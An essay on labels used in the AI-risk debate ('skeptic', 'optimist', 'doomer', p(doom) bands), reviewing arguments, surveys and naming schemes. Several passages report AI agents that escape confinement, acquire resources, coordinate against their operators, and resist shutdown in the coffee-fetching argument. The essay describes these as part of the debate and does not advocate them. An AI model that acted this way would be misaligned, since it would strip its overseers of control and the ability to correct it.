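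**How-skeptics** accept that superintelligence may arrive but don't think it could take over the world. They argue that people can isolate it or switch it off, that the cleverest people are rarely the most powerful, or that many rival AI systems would keep one another in check. Steven Pinker's argument that AI depends on people for chips and electricity is another example. To change their minds, how-skeptics would have to learn that AI systems can escape confinement, acquire resources and cooperate against their operators. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that built their own message boards are some evidence of this, though they were far from able to survive without OpenAI's computers.

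**Why-skeptics** think a superintelligence would have no reason to harm people. Some believe that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover the correct morality and follow it. Others think that most goals are harmless, or that AI will care about what its builders intended. Yampolskiy quotes Yann LeCun's argument that evolution gave people the drive to control resources and influence others, and that we have no reason to build such drives into machines. LeCun adds that engineers would have to be extremely talented to build a robot that destroys everything between it and a cup of coffee, and extremely stupid to leave out the safeguards.

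The usual reply is that a robot can't fetch coffee if it's switched off, so it may resist being switched off even without a drive for self-preservation. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a similar reply to Shermer, who thinks AI is safe because it lacks emotions such as aggression: a heat-seeking missile has no aggression either, but it still steers toward its target. This shows that a machine can be deadly without emotions. But people chose the missile's target, and Why-skeptics doubt that AI would choose to target humanity. To be persuaded, they would have to learn that capable AI systems often understand what people want but do something else, and that better training doesn't make this rare.

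**Solvabilists** think the danger is real but that people will deal with it in time, perhaps with AI's help. To change their minds, they would have to learn that safety methods stop working as AI becomes more capable, or that companies are too rushed to use them. Many Solvabilists aren't skeptics of AI risk in any ordinary sense, and those who think the solution will require years of expensive work are very concerned about it.

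**Anthropociders** think it would be good if AI replaced humanity. They may consider AI the next stage of evolution, or think that humanity causes too much suffering to be worth preserving. They might agree with Yudkowsky about what will happen, so they aren't skeptics about extinction. Some would change their minds if they learned that the machines would not be conscious, but others say that joy, love and consciousness don't matter, and no discovery about AI is likely to persuade them. The name, which likens them to murderers, is the only one of the five that is plainly an insult.

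Many people combine weaker versions of the first four positions. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to each of four steps, assuming the earlier ones happen: superintelligence arrives this century, it is able to take over, it wants to, and people fail to prevent it. Multiplying these gives about 6%, close to the median AI researcher's estimate. If she puts each step at 20%, she gets 0.16%, close to the skeptical forecasters' estimate, without being sure about any one step.

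Shermer similarly argues that doomsday scenarios need a long series of events, and that a failure at any point would prevent the apocalypse. Such calculations are weak because disaster may come about in more than one way. Yampolskiy's main example is someone who builds a dangerous AI on purpose, which would make the Why-skeptics' arguments about AI's default goals irrelevant. Dividing a story into more steps can also make it seem less likely than it is, because few people give any step a chance as high as 99%.

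### Who deserves to be called a skeptic

People with high concern may not want to accept that their opponents are careful doubters. Bender and colleagues describe their podcast as applying "ridicule as praxis" to the idea of human-level AI, and ridicule isn't a careful way to weigh evidence. The business professor Ethan Mollick has asked critics to test AI on the hardest cases before concluding that it doesn't work. Bender answered "No, thank you", because it isn't her job to test companies' products for them.

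She is entitled to refuse, and nobody needs to use a chatbot to study what it does to the people who label its data. But a person who says that AI can't do something should at least keep up with other people's tests of whether it can. Some people with low concern do this conscientiously and others don't, so "skeptic" gives some of them credit that they haven't earned. (Scientific debunkers had the same complaint about climate "skeptics".)

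The word isn't always a compliment, either. Salvaggio writes that people in AI policy meetings apologize for sounding like skeptics, and insist they aren't, before they raise a doubt. In his experience a skeptic is "the worst thing you can be in the AI world", someone others suspect of lacking imagination or not having kept up. A scientist might be pleased to be called an AI skeptic in a newspaper, but much less pleased to be called one by her manager at an AI company.

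"Skeptic" can also make a confident forecast sound like modest doubt. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.01% is confident that it won't happen. If she had no idea, she would have reason to be careful, as people usually are about crossing a bridge that may not hold. Skeptics can reply that they would never get anything done if they took precautions against every disaster they couldn't rule out. That is sensible, but they would need to show that AI risk resembles the many false alarms of the past.

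People with high concern are also skeptics, because they doubt that AI is safe. The imaginary computer scientist who puts the chance of extinction at 20% might say that she has heard companies' assurances and finds the evidence for them too weak. Yampolskiy argues that AI developers, like other manufacturers, have the burden of proving that their products are safe. On that view, someone who trusts a company's safety claims is a believer rather than a skeptic.

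Yampolskiy uses "AI safety skeptic" to mean someone who accepts that AI is dangerous but doubts that anyone can make it safe. Readers who saw the phrase without his definition would probably assume it meant someone who thinks AI safety research is a waste of time because AI isn't dangerous.

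## "Optimist" and "pessimist"

"Optimist" and "pessimist" are familiar opposites, and both are polite enough to use to someone's face. "Skeptic" has no natural opposite in the AI debate, since "believer" sounds religious. Some people with low concern call themselves "AI optimists", whereas hardly anyone chooses the label "AI risk denier". *Some reasons to not say doomer* suggested "AI pessimist" for people who think bad outcomes are quite likely.

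People have disagreed about what optimism is for almost as long as the word has existed. French Jesuits coined it in 1737 for the philosopher Leibniz's reasoned doctrine that God had created the best of all possible worlds. In Voltaire's *Candide* (1759), the hero calls optimism a mania for insisting that all is well when things are going badly. People have disagreed in much the same way about whether AI optimists hold a reasoned belief or just insist that all is well.

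### The people who took the name in 2023

In late 2023 two machine-learning researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, started an "AI Optimists" website with an essay called "AI is easy to control". According to Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argued that developers can directly adjust everything inside an AI system as they train it, even if they don't understand how it works. They also argued that human values are easy to learn, so an AI would pick them up well before it could destroy civilization.

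Nate Soares (2023) replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that an AI will obviously be able to figure out what people want, and that the hard part is making it care.

Belrose later explained that she and Pope used "optimism" for the belief that making AI pursue the right goals is easy, together with a few ethical and political values. The belief is clear and testable, but the values make the name less useful to other people. Belrose and Pope supported open-source AI, so someone who agreed that AI is easy to control but wanted governments to restrict open-source AI would fit only part of their definition.

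Earlier writers had used "optimist" only to describe someone's forecast. *Why AI risk might be solved*, a newsletter by the researcher Rohin Shah, describes four researchers, including Shah, who were optimistic that AI safety would be solved "by default". Shah thought there was a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without any extra effort. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Scott Alexander used "optimists" for people who expect AI to be smart enough to help prevent a catastrophe before it is smart enough to cause one. He agreed with that forecast but still put the chance of extinction at about one in three. Among people who take the risk of extinction seriously, an optimist may just be someone who worries less than the others.

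Belrose also wrote of "the Optimist community", and a commenter on Soares's post asked her not to invent a tribe. Another commenter answered that the rationalist and effective altruist communities were already pessimistic, and that the new name was a reaction to them. The first commenter disputed this by quoting some of those communities' best-known members. The researcher Paul Christiano, for example, had put the total risk at 10–20%, which he considered "high enough to obsess over". That makes him a pessimist if the word means someone who obsesses over the worst outcome, but not if it means someone who expects it.

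### Belief or temperament

A novelist who had written about 70 books objected to the name "AI Optimism". He defined optimism as a tendency to give good outcomes more weight than they deserve and bad outcomes less. He didn't object to optimism in general, since nobody had wanted his first three books and the fourth became a bestseller. A fourth failure would have done him little harm, but he thought optimism about superintelligence was more like optimism about an unknown mushroom, which could kill the person who ate it.

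Belrose answered that "optimism" can mean believing that things will probably turn out well, which needn't be irrational. Someone else compared it to saying "I'm optimistic about my relationship", which a person might say because of the evidence, including many years of it. The novelist accepted that the word has both uses but still thought that people who call themselves optimists sound biased.

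Ordinary English gives each side some support. "She's optimistic about the election" means that she expects a good result and doesn't imply that she is a cheerful person, whereas "She's an optimist" describes her character. Belrose and Pope meant something like a forecast, but the name they chose sounds like a description of character.

If the words describe temperament, they treat both sides equally, but only by criticizing the judgment of both. The novelist said that someone who followed the evidence perfectly could be neither an optimist nor a pessimist. By his definition, a reader who learns that a pessimist puts the chance of extinction at 20% should assume that the true figure is lower, and one who learns that an optimist puts it at 1% should assume that it is higher.

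The novelist conceded that some people with high concern may be biased toward expecting bad outcomes, but he thought this bias was useful when the stakes were high. That seems wrong. Someone who correctly estimates a 5% chance that a mushroom is poisonous already has an excellent reason not to eat it, and gains nothing by convincing herself that it probably is.

In practice, "pessimist" is the harsher criticism. Another commenter on Soares's post distinguished an "epistemic" optimist, who thinks doom is unlikely, from a "dispositional" one, who is hopeful by nature. Hopefulness is usually a good trait, so "optimism" sounds morally better than "pessimism" even when the speaker is only making a forecast. The commenter worried that people would start to treat believing doom is unlikely as a virtue, instead of finding out whether the belief is true.

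Temperament surely influences forecasts. Masley (2026), in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn't feel like choosing options*, calls himself "temperamentally upbeat" and admits that he is drawn to the view that AI risk is low partly because worrying about catastrophe doesn't suit the kind of person he wants to be. He adds that the same impulse would have made him play down the threat of both world wars. But he overcame it in early 2020, when he was a schoolteacher and told his students to take their things home every day because he expected COVID to close the school. The school closed about a week and a half later. A reader who knew only that Masley was an optimist would have wrongly guessed that he expected it to stay open.

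The views of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also make it hard to explain forecasts by temperament. In "Are you just pessimistic?", a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they are much more optimistic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies, and somewhat less worried than most people about nuclear war. They think the future will probably be wonderful if humanity avoids wiping itself out. They consider themselves "realists" by disposition, rather than optimists or pessimists.

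### What "optimist" meant in 2025 and 2026

Since 2023 people have used "optimist" in several other ways. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, says in *Import AI 431* that technology pessimists think AGI is impossible and technology optimists expect it. He is an optimist in this sense, but he is also frightened, and he compares the latest AI systems to a pile of clothes on a chair that seems to move in the dark. Yudkowsky is also an optimist by these definitions because he expects AGI to arrive, even though he expects it to kill everyone.

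The science fiction writer David Brin (2025) puts "optimists" in quotation marks in *AI ‘optimists’ who are down on us*, where he applies the word to technology billionaires who have great hopes for AI but very little faith in democracy. He says that they want to replace democracy with an all-powerful "CEO-monarch", and that some members of this movement have built mountaintop fortresses and hope to hasten the collapse of civilization.

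Other writers use "optimistic" to describe hopes about AI's effects on everyday life. Burgess (2026), in *Young people should be optimistic about AI*, cites an estimate by *The Economist* that AI has created about a million American jobs and destroyed about 200,000. He also thinks AI could improve education. His subtitle ends with "Enough with the doomerism!", but someone who fears extinction from AI could agree with him about jobs and education.

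Writers also tend to use "optimist," the more flattering word, without "pessimist." On December 2, 2026, RealClearPolitics linked to a Vox article under the headline *The Case for Optimism and the Trouble With AI Doomers*, which contrasts optimism with "doomers" rather than "pessimists." Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism* rejects both positions in its title and recommends "a balanced, enterprising optimism." The two words are roughly equally respectful only when a writer uses both, and even then people compete to be called optimists.

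### Critics, treaty supporters and people who welcome replacement

A person can be very pessimistic about AI without expecting it to kill everyone. Emily Bender is one example. Another is Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit critical of the industry. She said of warnings about extinction that "a lot of this is more rhetoric than grounded analysis", according to AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence looms* (2023).

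Doom or Bloom's *How will AI change our future?*, an online map of opinions about AI, places people on a single line from "doom" to "bloom". It puts Ed Zitron, a writer who thinks the AI boom is a bubble, fourth from the doom end, next to Geoffrey Hinton. Bender is closer to doom than Yoshua Bengio. Scott Alexander, who thinks the chance of extinction is at least one in five, is closer to bloom than the economist Daron Acemoglu, known for doubting that AI will raise productivity much. The line may fairly rank how bad people think AI will be for society, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know who fears extinction.

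Someone can also expect superintelligence to be a catastrophe but be hopeful about preventing it. One participant in a forum discussion of these labels said he could call himself an AI optimist because he thought a treaty against superintelligence was quite achievable. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly think humanity can "hit the brakes". A fatalist might agree with all three about what superintelligence would do but believe that nobody can stop it.

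The same participant pointed out that some people expect AI to wipe out humanity and are optimists because they would be glad if it did. *Why I am an AI optimist*, by a pseudonymous writer, comes close to this view. The writer sees no difference in principle, in evolutionary terms, between a human child and an AI that evolves from humans. Parents normally hope their children will outlive them, so a person who thinks this way could welcome the end of humanity.

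Another commenter on Soares's post said the words cause confusion because they combine how likely an outcome is, how good or bad it would be, and whether a person has the will and a plan to do something about it. By this account, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, is pessimistic about the likelihood of disaster but has plenty of drive to prevent it. Someone else might put the chance of extinction below 1% and despair because she can't think of a way to lower it further.

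### What LeCun and Bengio disagreed about

In October 2023 Yann LeCun and Bengio argued about AI risk on Facebook. The Peak's *The godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* described the exchange as a rare case of intelligent debate in a comments section. Journalists and commenters called LeCun an optimist and Bengio a pessimist. These labels prompted the forum post that proposed "AI strategist" instead.

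LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, began by calling on a "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers to speak up. Bengio answered his points one by one, and LeCun responded, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash*.

| Subject | LeCun | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Engineers should design AI for safety instead of imagining catastrophes. | Nobody knows how to make future powerful AI safe, and even safe AI could lead to misuse or concentrate power. |
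| Agency | People can make AI powerful, reliable and safe. | People do have agency, but they invest 50 to 100 times as much in AI's capabilities as in safety and governance. |
| Open models | Open-source platforms are the best way to make AI safe. | Open source is good in general, but open-sourcing very powerful AI would be like giving everyone dangerous weapons. |
| Precaution | A lot of money already goes into safety, and AI isn't a weapon, because its purpose is to enhance human intelligence. | Prudence doesn't require belief in any particular scenario, and restricting access to powerful AI would reduce the harm. |

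"Optimist" fits LeCun fairly well here, since he thinks that AI will go well and that people can make sure of it. "Pessimist" fits Bengio less well. He agreed that people have agency, and he wanted them to spend more on safety, which would be pointless if he thought the problem was hopeless. He also said that the issue was prudence, and Business Insider quotes him as saying that "there's too much uncertainty, and the stakes are too high". People buy fire insurance for the same reasons, and that doesn't make them pessimists.

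LeCun also had fears. In another post, which Business Insider also quotes, he told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open-source code. Bengio had also listed excessive concentration of power among the dangers of AI. LeCun and Bengio seem to have shared this fear but disagreed about whether giving everyone access to powerful AI would make things better or much worse. A reader who knew only that one was an optimist and the other a pessimist would not know that they were arguing about open-source software.

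### "It's not that deep"

One reader of the forum post dismissed this kind of analysis. He wrote that AI optimists think AI will go well and AI pessimists think it will go poorly, and added, "It's not that deep." The post's author replied that everyone thinks AI could go well, and asked whether the reader supported open-source AI or a pause in development.

The reader was right that the author expected too much of a word. People don't expect "vegetarian" to reveal someone's views on farm subsidies, and no single word could convey a person's probabilities, reasons and policies. "Optimist" is clear enough in a discussion of whether superintelligence will kill everyone, because listeners know what the optimist expects to go well.

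Newspaper readers often don't know what an "AI optimist" is optimistic about. They may have just read that AI is creating jobs, or that it is a bubble, and the term could refer to either subject. A writer can fix this by using the adjective and naming the subject, as in "optimistic about keeping superintelligent AI under control", which also sounds less like a remark about the person's character. This doesn't settle how worried someone must be to count as pessimistic. The imaginary computer scientist, who gives humanity an 80% chance of surviving, might be called pessimistic, though everyone would call her optimistic about a horse if she gave it the same chance of winning.

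## Labels defined by probabilities and stated views

Calling someone pessimistic about AI doesn't specify how pessimistic they are. One way to be more exact is to define labels by p(doom), so that a person's estimate determines their label. Another is to group people by their beliefs about AI and name those beliefs.

### Bensinger's snapshots and his scale

Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI, first tried doing without labels. In December 2023 he complained in *AI Views Snapshots* that people discussing AI risk on Twitter mostly wanted to know which tribe someone belonged to. He wanted "more concrete claims, details, and probabilities", so he made a picture with questions about AI and encouraged people to post their own versions.

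Scott Alexander's June 2026 list of his opinions serves the same purpose. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A reader can disagree with any of these figures without guessing what he meant. But such a list is too long for a headline, so people still want short names.

In 2024 Bensinger proposed four labels. MIRI's *July 2024 Newsletter* reported the proposal, and AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* lists the labels and their approximate limits.

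| Label | p(doom) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AGI risk fractionalist | Below 2% | Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (about 1%) |
| AGI-wary | 2–20% | The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey (5%) |
| AGI-alarmed | 20–80% | Scott Alexander (20–33%) |
| AGI-grim | Above 80% | Roman Yampolskiy (over 99%) |

These labels improve on "doomer" by giving different names to people at 5% and people at 95%. None of the four is an insult.

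The cut-offs are awkward, though, because Bensinger set them at round numbers, which people also tend to choose for their estimates. The imaginary computer scientist, at exactly 20%, is on the border between wary and alarmed. So is Elon Musk, whose estimate is around 20% according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while Dario Amodei's 10–25% straddles it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, moved from the lower edge of "AGI-alarmed" to the upper one. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues report in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026) that he raised his estimate from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023.

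The scale is also much finer at the top than at the bottom. The skeptical forecasters' 0.12% and an estimate of 1.9% are in the same band, although the second is about 16 times the first. Many of Bensinger's colleagues at MIRI have very high estimates, and to them everyone below 2% may look much alike. A superforecaster designing the scale might have put three bands below 2% and one above it.

"Wary", "alarmed" and "grim" also describe moods, which may not match a person's estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90% but would be glad to see machines replace humanity isn't grim about it, and someone who puts it at 1% may still be very alarmed. "Fractionalist" avoids this problem, but readers could take it for a misprint of "factionalist".

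Bensinger had separate names for what people want done, including "AGI eventualist" and "AGI variabilist". An eventualist presumably wants AGI to be built eventually, but few readers would guess what "variabilist" means. AISafety.info explains that these names refer to policies about whether and when to build AGI, which people who say "doomer" tend to confuse with the likelihood of extinction.

Whatever names are used, it is a good idea to separate how likely people think extinction is from when they think AGI should be built. When Field asked AI experts when people should build AGI, 23% chose as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% "eventually, but not soon" and 7% never. Someone who thinks extinction is 50% likely could choose "eventually" to allow time for safety research, while someone who thinks it is 1% likely could choose the same answer to allow time to retrain workers.

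### What p(doom) leaves open

A scale based on p(doom) works only if people use the term the same way. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, whose author wants to slow AI down, argues that they don't, and that people worried about AI should stop using it. The term can refer to the chance of extinction within ten years or within 200. Some people assume AGI will arrive, while others include the chance that it never does. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it for the chance that AI ever kills us. Some people even include nuclear war and climate change.

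The most serious ambiguity is which outcomes count as doom. One reader of the post imagined a conversation between Alice and Bob, who both think that people will very probably lose control of the future to AI but survive. Alice counts this as doom and puts her p(doom) at 90%, while Bob counts only extinction and puts his at 5%. On Bensinger's scale, Alice is therefore "grim" and Bob is "wary".

The 2023 survey of AI researchers counted permanent and severe disempowerment along with extinction. But when *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked forum readers what "doom" meant, about 80% of the 21 who answered did not include disempowerment. The sample was tiny and self-selected, but even these readers, who follow the subject, disagreed about what the word meant.

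The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more broadly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. On a strict reading, this could include a future in which everyone lives happily in our solar system while AI takes the rest of the universe. Someone who thinks such a future is likely could put the probability of existential catastrophe at over 90% and the probability of doom, meaning that something terrible happens to people, at 20%.

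A person's p(doom) also depends on the deadline. One reader of *Stop talking about p(doom)* on the Effective Altruism Forum described people who think that today's language models won't lead to AGI, but that real AGI will be hard to control. They may have a low p(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100. *AI doom highlights* argued that AGI would need a very different kind of algorithm, and commenters told its author that he was still a doomer, but with "longer timelines".

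A person's band can also depend on the condition attached to the probability, even when the outcome and the deadline stay the same. Suppose a colleague of the scientist thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will build superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that it would kill everyone if they did. Her chance of extinction from superintelligence this century is 10% of 50%, or 5%, which makes her AGI-wary. Her chance of extinction assuming that superintelligence arrives is 50%, which makes her AGI-alarmed. If she becomes convinced that superintelligence is coming soon, her 5% will rise to nearly 50%, even though she has learned nothing new about how dangerous it would be.

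People can also be unsure which picture of the future is right. *The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox* describes someone who gives a 5% chance to a picture in which catastrophe is almost certain, 70% to one in which it has about a 1% chance, and 25% to one in which the chance is about one in a trillion. Her average is about 5.7%, and most of it comes from the picture she thinks least likely. She counts as AGI-wary if she reports this average, but as a fractionalist if she reports the 1% from the picture she thinks most likely.

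These differences may explain why some people's reported figures conflict. A list that Amadori and colleagues quote puts Geoffrey Hinton at 50%, while Axios puts him at 10–20%. The same list puts Paul Christiano at 50%, though he has also put the total risk at 10–20%. From the numbers alone, a reader can't tell whether these men changed their minds or were answering different questions. Writing "She puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 20%" instead of "Her p(doom) is 20%" avoids most of the confusion.

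### How a 1% risk can justify high concern

Even a clear estimate doesn't show how concerned someone is. A 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. The expected number is an average that combines a 99% chance that nobody dies with a 1% chance that everybody does.

*X-risk agnosticism* points out that a 1% chance is very low for rain but distressingly high for everyone dying. Its author could imagine lowering an estimate from 1% to 0.1%, which would still leave 8 million expected deaths. The skeptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12% implies 9.6 million expected deaths. Someone in Bensinger's lowest band can therefore be highly concerned.

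*The basic argument for AI safety* says that even a 1% chance of building, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. A reader objected that there is little or no evidence that such technology is near. The objection is fair, because even a 1% estimate needs support. Otherwise anyone could demand urgent action against any imagined disaster by giving it a 1% chance.

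People who agree that AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction may still disagree about precautions. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, postponing it for three years would mean 90 million deaths that it could have prevented. Even if the delay removed the extinction risk completely, it would save fewer lives in expectation, 80 million (1% of 8 billion). Someone who doubts that AI would prevent so many deaths, or who also counts the future generations that would never be born after an extinction, could still favor the delay.

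"Low concern" is a poor label for people with a low p(doom), since it refers to how much worry and precaution they think the risk deserves. A reporter who knows only that someone puts the risk at 1% can't tell whether that person has low concern without asking what they think people should do about it. The answer will be less exact than a number, since worry and precaution are matters of degree.

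### Doomers, worriers and dismissers

*Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, a 2023 post, sorted people partly by how worried they are. Doomers think AI will almost certainly doom us, often giving a p(doom) above 95%. Worriers think there are many ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe but are less sure that it will. Dismissers say that nobody should worry about existential risk from AGI and that the risk should not influence policy.

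The worriers' estimates run from less than 0.1% to more than 90%, so worriers fall into all four of Bensinger's bands. Some think researchers need to build more advanced AI to learn how to make it safe, and others call that reckless. When a reader asked who could be worried and still want to push ahead, other people suggested Sam Altman and many people at Anthropic.

The post attributed most doomers' certainty to a "secret sauce" theory, which holds that intelligence depends on some core ability that humans have and chimpanzees lack. An AI that acquired this ability would very quickly become far more capable than people, and safety methods that worked on earlier systems would fail. The post named Eliezer Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, as doomers. But a reader replied that Leahy is so worried because he thinks no secret sauce is left to find and more data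 and computing power will be enough. Defining "doomer" by the secret sauce theory would therefore exclude him. The author accepted that expecting AGI very soon could also make someone nearly certain.

"Dismisser" is the most loaded of the three names, because dismissing an idea usually means rejecting it without much thought. The post's list of dismissers includes people who grant that AI may be a big problem but think every proposed remedy is worse. Someone with a p(doom) of 30% could reach that conclusion after years of study, rejecting the remedies without dismissing the danger.

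The author apologized in case the terms insulted anybody, and complained that people on all sides try to score points for their team. Still, the names reflect a point of view. The author admitted to not understanding at all why some people worry only about risks backed by rigorous scientific evidence. Those people would probably call themselves "empiricists" and everyone else "worriers".

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

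Field grouped beliefs instead of people. To find out which beliefs mattered, Field used the language model Claude to pick out experts' main objections to arguments about AI risk from 42 interviews that another researcher had conducted with AI experts. Field then turned the nine most common objections into statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The 111 experts in Field's survey rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

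Field called the two clusters of belief "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". These names describe views of a machine, so they don't insult anyone, and a person could agree with each view on some points. But "uncontrollable" is too strong, because a safety researcher who works on keeping AI under control presumably thinks this is possible. "AI as an agent that may be hard to control" would be more accurate.

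Seventy-seven percent of the experts (78% in Field's summary) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Agreement extended well beyond one cluster, averaging 4.71 on the five-point scale among safety researchers, 3.95 among academics and 3.71 in industry. The statement doesn't define "catastrophic", so someone who feared only that AI would help criminals attack power stations could agree with it. The result therefore doesn't mean that over three-quarters of experts are highly concerned about extinction.

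Field also asked how well the experts knew ideas from AI safety such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. It was known well or fairly well by 21%, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (Field's summary gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which understates the experts' familiarity.) Experts who knew such terms tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

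Field concluded that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety research rather than disagreement with it. The evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, and familiarity had almost no relation to whether experts thought researchers should be concerned. The pattern could also arise because unconvinced people stop reading.

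Field had each expert read one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and found no significant differences in how the texts changed their opinions. This result doesn't support the theory that skeptics just need more information, though one short text provides little information.

Field's sympathies show more in this explanation than in the names. The survey also found that the most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. A skeptic could as easily have concluded that people fear AI because they don't know how it works. Field did warn that both skepticism and undue alarm could do harm.

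### Dominance, extinction and replacement

Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at Leahy's company, Conjecture. They sort experts' views into three "doctrines" according to what AI will do to the world:

- The **dominance doctrine** predicts that whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else.
- The **extinction doctrine** predicts that people will lose control of superintelligence and die out or permanently lose power.
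- The **replacement doctrine** predicts that AI will do much of the work people do now, without ending humanity or overturning the basic structure of economics and politics.

These labels make it easy to see what people disagree about. Believers in dominance and believers in extinction both expect superintelligence soon, and differ mainly on whether its builders can control it. Believers in replacement expect AI to have less drastic effects, and most expect slower progress.

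Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts don't fit into one doctrine. They cite Amodei under all three. He has urged democracies to stay ahead in AI, given catastrophe a substantial chance, and written an essay about a future in which AI cures most diseases and the economy still exists. These views are compatible, because a person can think several futures possible. The three doctrines also have no obvious place for someone who expects superintelligence to arrive, remain under control and be spread among many competing countries and companies.

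The word "doctrine" makes all three views sound equally like something people accept on authority. The individual names are less even-handed. "Extinction" also covers futures in which people survive without power. Amadori and colleagues keep the name because extinction is the most common prediction and the other outcomes are about as bad and as irreversible. This shorthand is reasonable, but it can easily lead readers to think that everyone in the group predicts human extinction.

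"Replacement" is the least fair of the three names. It covers people who expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys, but it sounds like the view that machines should replace humanity. Yann LeCun, whom Amadori and colleagues consider one of the clearer cases in their scheme, would be unlikely to choose it. All three names suggest something most people would dread. People who hoped to see superintelligence built might have called one of the doctrines "abundance".

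Some other writers make their own side even more obvious. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, by a self-described skeptic, gives the most respectable of its four names to people like him. In *The Three AI Pills*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls people "ASI pilled" if they accept that artificial superintelligence could arrive and transform the world. The expression comes from the film *The Matrix*, in which the hero swallows a red pill and sees reality for the first time. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy would have to call himself "unpilled", which implies that he doesn't see reality.

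### Made-up numbers, and people without any

Supporters of effective accelerationism often object that a p(doom) is a made-up number, and some people on the other side partly agree. Hinton had just given his own estimate when he told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. LeCun also thinks any such estimate is a wild guess.

The uncertainty in these estimates could easily be larger than Bensinger's bands. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* suggested that such estimates might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A 10% chance of catastrophe is odds of 1:9, and dividing or multiplying those odds by ten gives a range from about 1% to 53%. That range covers the labels fractionalist, wary and alarmed.

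*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* argues that there is no single correct probability for a disaster like this. We can estimate the odds of a die roll from many past rolls, but we have no such record of civilizations building superintelligence, so people who start from different assumptions have too little evidence to bring them to agreement. A participant in the discussion added that even someone who could foresee the position of every atom would have to decide whether that arrangement counted as "doom".

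These are good reasons not to treat p(doom) as a measurement of the world, but weaker reasons not to use it to describe a person. A reporter who writes that the scientist puts extinction at 20% is reporting her opinion, which is a fact about her even if it is a guess. She can also give a range, such as 5–40%, which would show her uncertainty better than "AGI-alarmed" does.

*Stop talking about p(doom)* recommends ordinary phrases like "It's risky" for audiences who aren't used to probabilities. These phrases avoid false precision, but people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both use them. The post also warns that some people now state a high p(doom) to show group membership. If that became common, stating a number could encourage tribalism as much as the label "doomer" does.

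Many people have no probability to report, which makes them hard to label by one. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* thought that many machine-learning researchers don't consider literal extinction from AGI at all. Recording their view as 0% would wrongly imply a confident forecast about a subject they haven't thought about, and pressing them for a figure might only produce a polite guess.

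People who haven't given a probability may still have a view that a reporter can quote. LeCun appears at 0% in the list that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, but his comment in Axios is more informative. He called p(doom) "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which he could believe and still put the probability well above zero.

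## Experiments on whether a label changes judgment

Many arguments about "doomer" and "denier" depend on guesses about how people react to a name. One guess is that a noun makes a belief look like a fixed trait. Another is that a hostile name makes listeners less likely to believe what a person says. A name could have one effect without the other. "Vegetarian", for example, makes a diet sound permanent without making people trust vegetarians less. Psychologists have tested both guesses, but in experiments about elections, conspiracy theories and eating carrots rather than AI.

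### Carrot-eaters and basketball fans

For *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers* (1999), the psychologists Susan Gelman and Gail Heyman told 115 children, aged five and seven, about imaginary people such as Rose, who eats a lot of carrots. Half the children heard "She is a carrot-eater", and the other half "She eats carrots whenever she can". The children who heard nouns judged the people's characteristics to be significantly more stable over time and in different circumstances.

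If anything, the verb phrase describes a keener eater than the noun does, since many carrot-eaters don't eat carrots at every opportunity. So the children probably weren't just reacting to a stronger description of Rose's appetite. The word "creature-believers" in the title also suggests that the effect can extend beyond food to beliefs.

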